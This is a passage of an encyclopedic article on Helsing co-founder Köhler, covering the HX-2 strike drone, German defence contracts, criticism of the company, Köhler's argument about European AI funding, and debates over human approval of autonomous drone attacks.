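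Much of the cost of an aircraft is likely to lie outside the shared software, in work such as strengthening wings and securing a supply of motors. In June 2025 Helsing (2025) agreed to buy the aircraft manufacturer Grob, citing its expertise in building aircraft from composite materials. In February 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that the defence electronics company Hensoldt would work with it on the CA-1.

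Certification also limits what products can share. Software on a Eurofighter must not endanger the pilot, but the HX-2 has nobody on board and destroys itself when it hits its target, so an engine that works on the drone may not be safe enough for the jet. Köhler was speaking four months before Helsing announced the contract to integrate Cirra into the Eurofighter, so his example came from a system still in development.

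Some manufacturing lessons from the HX-2 did carry over to the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider. Amelia Gould, who leads Helsing's maritime division, told the journalists that the glider also used simple parts and as few suppliers as possible. Workers could assemble the core frame of an HX-2 drone in about 45 minutes, not counting motors and electronics. But both the drone and the glider are fairly simple machines, unlike a combat jet.

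### Criticism, orders and a lost contract

In April 2025 Bloomberg reported allegations that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software faulty. Former employees, investors and military experts were among those raising concerns. Other reports describe targeting faults in HX-2s in Ukraine. Helsing disputes these reports and points to more than 100 missions with positive evaluations, according to *Helsing* by the trade site Robotics Press. The site considers the question unresolved without independent verification.

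The number of successful missions means little without the number of failures. A hundred successes in 110 missions would be a strong record, but a hundred in 400 would support the critics. Helsing says the HX-2 costs significantly less per unit than conventional systems, but that doesn't show whether it is expensive compared with other drones.

Despite the criticism, the German armed forces awarded Helsing an initial €269 million contract for the HX-2 in February 2026, according to Sacra. The agreement allowed purchases of up to €1.46 billion, but parliament's budget committee capped them at €1 billion per manufacturer and required further approval for later orders. According to government documents described by Burger (2026), planned strike drone orders from Helsing and its German competitor Stark totalled €536 million. Helsing's initial contract was almost exactly half of that, which suggests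 that the government wanted two suppliers.

Politico Europe reported in 2026 that the German government also intended to award Helsing a €580 million contract for the core software and test architecture of the Combat Fighter System Nucleus programme. This would be a large order for the kind of common foundation Köhler had described. Helsing was less successful at sea. It lost the contract for the Royal Navy's Atlantic Net, a system of underwater sensors, to Ocean Infinity, and closed the Plymouth factory it had set up to build the SG-1 Fathom.

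## Public appearances and stated views

Köhler speaks in public much less often than Reil and Scherf, who do most of Helsing's interviews and conference talks. His known public comments are a few conversations with journalists and some written statements for press releases, including one in Airforce Technology about Helsing's first drone factory.

| Date | Occasion | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interview with *Wired* | Change of career, battlefield software, recruitment |
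| July 2024 | Joint statement with Reil and Scherf | Funding round |
| 2 December 2024 | Written statement | Launch of the HX-2 |
| February 2025 | Written statement | First drone factory |
| 9 or 10 July 2025 | Helsing's first press day, Munich | European AI, shared technology |
| July 2025 or later | Remarks to a Ukrainian news agency | Helsing's early work |
| Autumn 2025 | Briefing for selected journalists | Development of the HX-2 |

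Some of the dates are uncertain. Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* dates the press event to 9 July, while Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* gives 10 July. Köhler's remarks to Ukrinform may come from the same event, since the article also quotes Scherf and Brünjes, who both spoke there. The report on the autumn briefing by the German defence news site hartpunkt, which UAS Vision republished in English, is undated. Meta-Defense's *[Flash] HX-2* (2025) cited hartpunkt on the drone on 10 November, so the briefing probably took place before then.

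No panel, podcast or conference talk by Köhler has been found, nor has a long interview with him in German. His colleagues usually speak at these events. Bordes spoke for Helsing at a June 2023 panel on AI and democracy, according to INSEAD's *TECH TALK X*. Euroforum lists Scherf in a discussion with the head of the German armed forces in January 2024. Benjamin Tallis, Helsing's "Head of Thought Leadership", spoke at a Berlin panel in September 2025 (AIDAQ's *Can AI fight?*).

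Köhler's written statements are short and concern products. In his February 2025 statement, quoted in *Helsing HX-2 drones* (2025), he said, "We solve the hard problems in the software layer, not the electronics". He called the HX-2 the first of a range of products built on this idea. Scherf told Ukrinform that Helsing also makes hardware because armed forces wanted new capabilities faster than the company could integrate its software with their existing equipment.

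### The argument about European AI

Köhler's longest public argument dates from the July 2025 press day and concerns why Europe lags in AI. As Resilience Media reported it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI research takes computing power and money on a scale that public universities lack.
2. European governments spread their funds over separate national projects and do not pick champions.
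3. Small firms that each work on one problem may look competitive for a couple of years, but then a US company with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the resources overtakes them.
4. Europe therefore needs private companies that concentrate money and talent on the whole problem.

Resilience Media attributes the worry about small firms to Reil and Scherf, and the prediction that a US company "annihilates" them to Köhler. He stated the conclusion somewhat less directly, saying that companies like Helsing can succeed because they have raised enough private capital to hire the best people. Helsing raises money from investors and sells to governments, so it gains if they believe this.

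Köhler said that state-of-the-art research was no longer possible in public academia and that "you only find this at Meta, at Google, at Tesla". This is plausible for the largest models, which cost more to train than a university department can spend, but too strong for AI research in general. The 2024 cell classifier that limited Köhler's 2019 finding required 22.2 million cells, which supports his point about scale, but its authors included Theis, from the public institute where Köhler had worked. Köhler's eye study made progress with a network of only about 125,000 weights because the researchers had found a good training task.

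Helsing still works with public research institutions. According to Großwald's *Helsing Moves From Software Into Hardware With Its Area 9 Lab*, the first academic partners for its RX-1 research robot are ETH Zurich and INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The partnership fits a weaker version of Köhler's claim, that universities still have the ideas and people but increasingly depend on companies for equipment.

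The claim about governments looks weaker now than it did in July 2025. If resources decide the outcome, as Köhler argued, the planned public spending is too large to dismiss. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that EU leaders had discussed AI in Dublin, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, at a total cost of about €30 billion, an average of €4.3 billion each. Helsing had raised nearly €1.4 billion by mid-2025 and another $1.8 billion a year later, or roughly €3 billion in total, and it has to pay for factories and aircraft as well as AI.

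Köhler said a lab needed both computing power and "a big enough problem to solve". The gigafactories would provide the computing power, but not a research goal or a team. Seven sites could also reproduce the fragmentation he criticised if each host country runs its own for national projects. Much would depend on whether one research group could book most of a centre for several months or hundreds of users would each receive a small share.

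Germany has started to pick champions, including Helsing. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany intends to award the company a €580 million software contract, which would salvage part of FCAS, a failed European fighter programme. FCAS pooled money from several countries, which Köhler wants more of, but its failure suggests that pooling is not enough if the partners cannot agree on how to spend the money. Germany has split its strike drone orders between Helsing and Stark, which gives each company less money but protects the army if one drone performs poorly.

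The prediction about small firms is harder to judge because the "couple of years" have not yet passed. For now, such firms are attracting money. Resilience Media reported in October 2026 that funding for European defence start-ups was on course to quadruple to $10.5 billion that year. Helsing's July round would be about 17% of this, so capital is concentrating to some extent, but most of it is going to other companies. The differences in size are as large as Köhler described. DOD Solution, an Estonian-Ukrainian company working on onboard autonomy for drones, raised $2.1 million in September 2026, and Helsing's round was more than 850 times larger.

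A larger rival can also buy a small firm instead of driving it out of business. The aerospace group Safran bought the French AI company Preligens, according to Sacra's *Helsing Europe’s Sovereign Defense AI*. Sacra also describes the British firm Adarga and the drone software maker Auterion as specialists that remain in the market. In October 2025 Helsing bought Blue Ocean, a specialist in autonomous underwater vehicles (Helsing's *Latest News*). Both buyers were European. Specialists can also combine their products through partnerships, as Helsing did with the Danish software company Systematic.

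A well-funded public laboratory could also buy computers and pay high salaries, so even if the argument for concentration is right, it does not show that the concentrated organisation must be private. Helsing's better argument for private capital is speed. Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* (2026) describes how the company develops weapons before governments order them. At the press day, Helsing's team said that such companies spend 30% to 40% on research and development, against about 3% at traditional firms that wait for a contract. Investors bear the loss if nobody buys the product, and they have a strong reason to press for orders once it exists.

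Helsing also takes money from outside Europe. Reil told the journalists in July 2025 that EU investors still owned 80% of the company. Dina (2026) reported in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* that American investors put money into the $1.8 billion round a year later. The effect on control is probably modest so far. If the new shares made up 10% of the company and Americans bought all of them, the EU share would have fallen from 80% to 72%, leaving aside any sales of existing shares. Several more rounds of this kind would make it difficult to present Helsing as Europe's answer to American capital.

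### Recruitment

Köhler told *Wired* in 2023 that job interviews at Helsing often turned into debates about the ethics of defence, and that most applicants began with a bias against it. He had been sceptical himself before he changed careers. Opposition was probably stronger among AI researchers in general, since the applicants he met had agreed to an interview with a defence company.

Helsing has nevertheless grown quickly. Its chief operating officer, Sam Rogerson, told journalists at the press day that people at large American technology companies were expensive to hire and wanted to be more than "coders for hire". He added that long experience was not necessarily an advantage in AI, because the most useful knowledge came from the previous two or three years.

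Scherf made a similar point about the staff's moral expectations in an interview with *Der Spiegel*. According to osna.fm's summary, *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*, he said many employees came from outside defence and wanted to be able to stand behind their products. Helsing's promises about human control therefore help it recruit as well as sell, and staff could leave if it broke them.

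### Human approval of attacks

Reil said in 2023 that Helsing did not make autonomous weapons. Since the company began building strike drones, its executives have emphasised that a human approves each attack. Scherf promised "full human control and oversight" when Helsing launched the HX-2, and told *Der Spiegel* that "No machine in our system makes any decision". That last statement is defensible only if "decision" means the decision to attack, because the HX-2 finds its own way to the target area, locates the target and steers the final dive.

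Brünjes, who leads the land division, explained more precisely at the press day that a human must sign off each attack. If the drone loses contact, it aborts, returns to the last point where it had a connection and waits for a human to decide again. Brünjes said that removing the human was technically possible, but Helsing had decided against it on moral grounds.

Other descriptions of the HX-2 differ on what happens when the connection fails. Rozouvan reported in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* in December 2024 that the drone could still find and engage targets. Meta-Defense also describes it as striking without a data link, with an operator "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. An operator in the loop has to approve an attack, while one on the loop supervises and can step in. The accounts are compatible if the drone completes only attacks that someone has already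 approved, or if Helsing has disabled a capability the drone has. In both cases, the safeguard is a setting and a policy that a later software update or a different customer could change.

Brünjes said human approval would be a different question in a full-scale war with Russia or China, because a country that required it could lose to an enemy that did not. Fiorenza gives Brünjes's title as vice-president of sales, so this may not be formal company policy. But the estimate that Germany needs 200,000 drones in storage is also based on a full-scale war with Russia, so many of those drones would be bought for a war in which he thought the rule might have to be set aside.

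The number of attacks would be a poor reason to drop human approval. If the German army used 2,000 drones a day and an operator spent one minute on each, the approvals would take about 33 hours, the working day of four or five people. The army would need more operators than that, since attacks come in bursts along a wide front, but still a small number. Jamming is a more serious problem. If a drone aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming its signal, so an army under heavy jamming would be tempted to let its drones attack without approval.

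Critics have also questioned how much human approval achieves, even when it is required. Herbert Lin of Stanford University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, have warned about soldiers relying too heavily on AI. Helsing replied that its software makes operators pause. A pause helps only if the operator has the time and information to find mistakes. If a system proposes 100 attacks and ten of the targets are wrong, an operator who accepts every proposal lets all ten mistakes through, while one who detects 80% of them lets through two. In both cases, a human has approved every attack that goes ahead.

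Helsing has since developed a simulator for training HX-2 operators. Barone (2026), in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, reports that it is meant to teach them the system's limitations and keep attacks under human control. This addresses the danger of soldiers trusting software they don't understand, but the description comes from Helsing's representatives and includes no test of whether trained operators make fewer mistakes.

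Helsing's plans for drone swarms could make careful review harder. *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that the company's partnership with Systematic aims for "less operators and more drones". If ten drones under one operator reach their targets within the same minute, the operator has an average of six seconds to review each.

Reil's 2023 statement that "we do not make autonomous weapons" also fits Helsing's newer products less well. Helsing's *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle* calls the CA-1 "an autonomous fighter jet". hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes CONTRA, which Helsing unveiled in October 2026, as an autonomous air defence system against jet-powered drones and cruise missiles. "Autonomous" can simply mean that a machine flies or tracks targets by itself. Shooting down a missile also raises fewer moral objections than attacking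 people, as long as the system does not mistake an airliner for a missile. Even so, Reil's statement now needs a definition of "autonomous weapons" that it did not need when Helsing made only software.

### Köhler on autonomy

Köhler's own remarks on autonomy concern what the HX-2 drone can do, and almost all of them come from the autumn 2025 briefing. He said the drone receives coordinates and a description of the target, flies to the area, finds the target and, once an operator confirms it, attacks on its own.

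Köhler considers the last three seconds before impact decisive, because the drone can no longer make up for a mistake. Meta-Defense gives the HX-2's top speed as about 219 kilometres an hour, while heise online gives 250. At those speeds the drone covers roughly 180 to 210 metres in three seconds, and a vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves 25 metres. The drone has to correct for the vehicle's movement and for changes in the wind within milliseconds, which a human operator could not do. Human approval must therefore come earlier, and the scene may change between approval and impact.

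Helsing had destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years to train the software, or roughly 3,100 in all. Köhler said that calibrating a system requires 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, which would take about two to two and a half years at that rate. Helsing therefore uses real flights mainly to improve a simulator, where it does most of the training.

Köhler said the HX-2's robustness "stands out positively from the crowd". The evidence since then is mixed. In January 2026, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) summarised reports of launch problems and faulty AI functions, which Helsing rejected. In June, Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone* (2026) reported 15 hits in 17 attacks during an exercise in Lithuania. That is a hit rate of 88%, but with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99%. An exercise also cannot fully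 reproduce the behaviour of an enemy trying to survive.

Köhler wants future versions to choose the angle that hits a tank where its armour is weakest, and to respond to countermeasures. If a crew hid behind smoke, for example, the drone could wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. Civilians might have arrived by then, but he did not say in the published account whether the operator would have to confirm the target a second time.

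Köhler has made no known public statement on AI regulation, on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), or on whether human approval should still be required in a major war. Reil, Scherf and Brünjes have spoken for the company on autonomous weapons, but there is no evidence whether Köhler agrees with them on the exception for a full-scale war.
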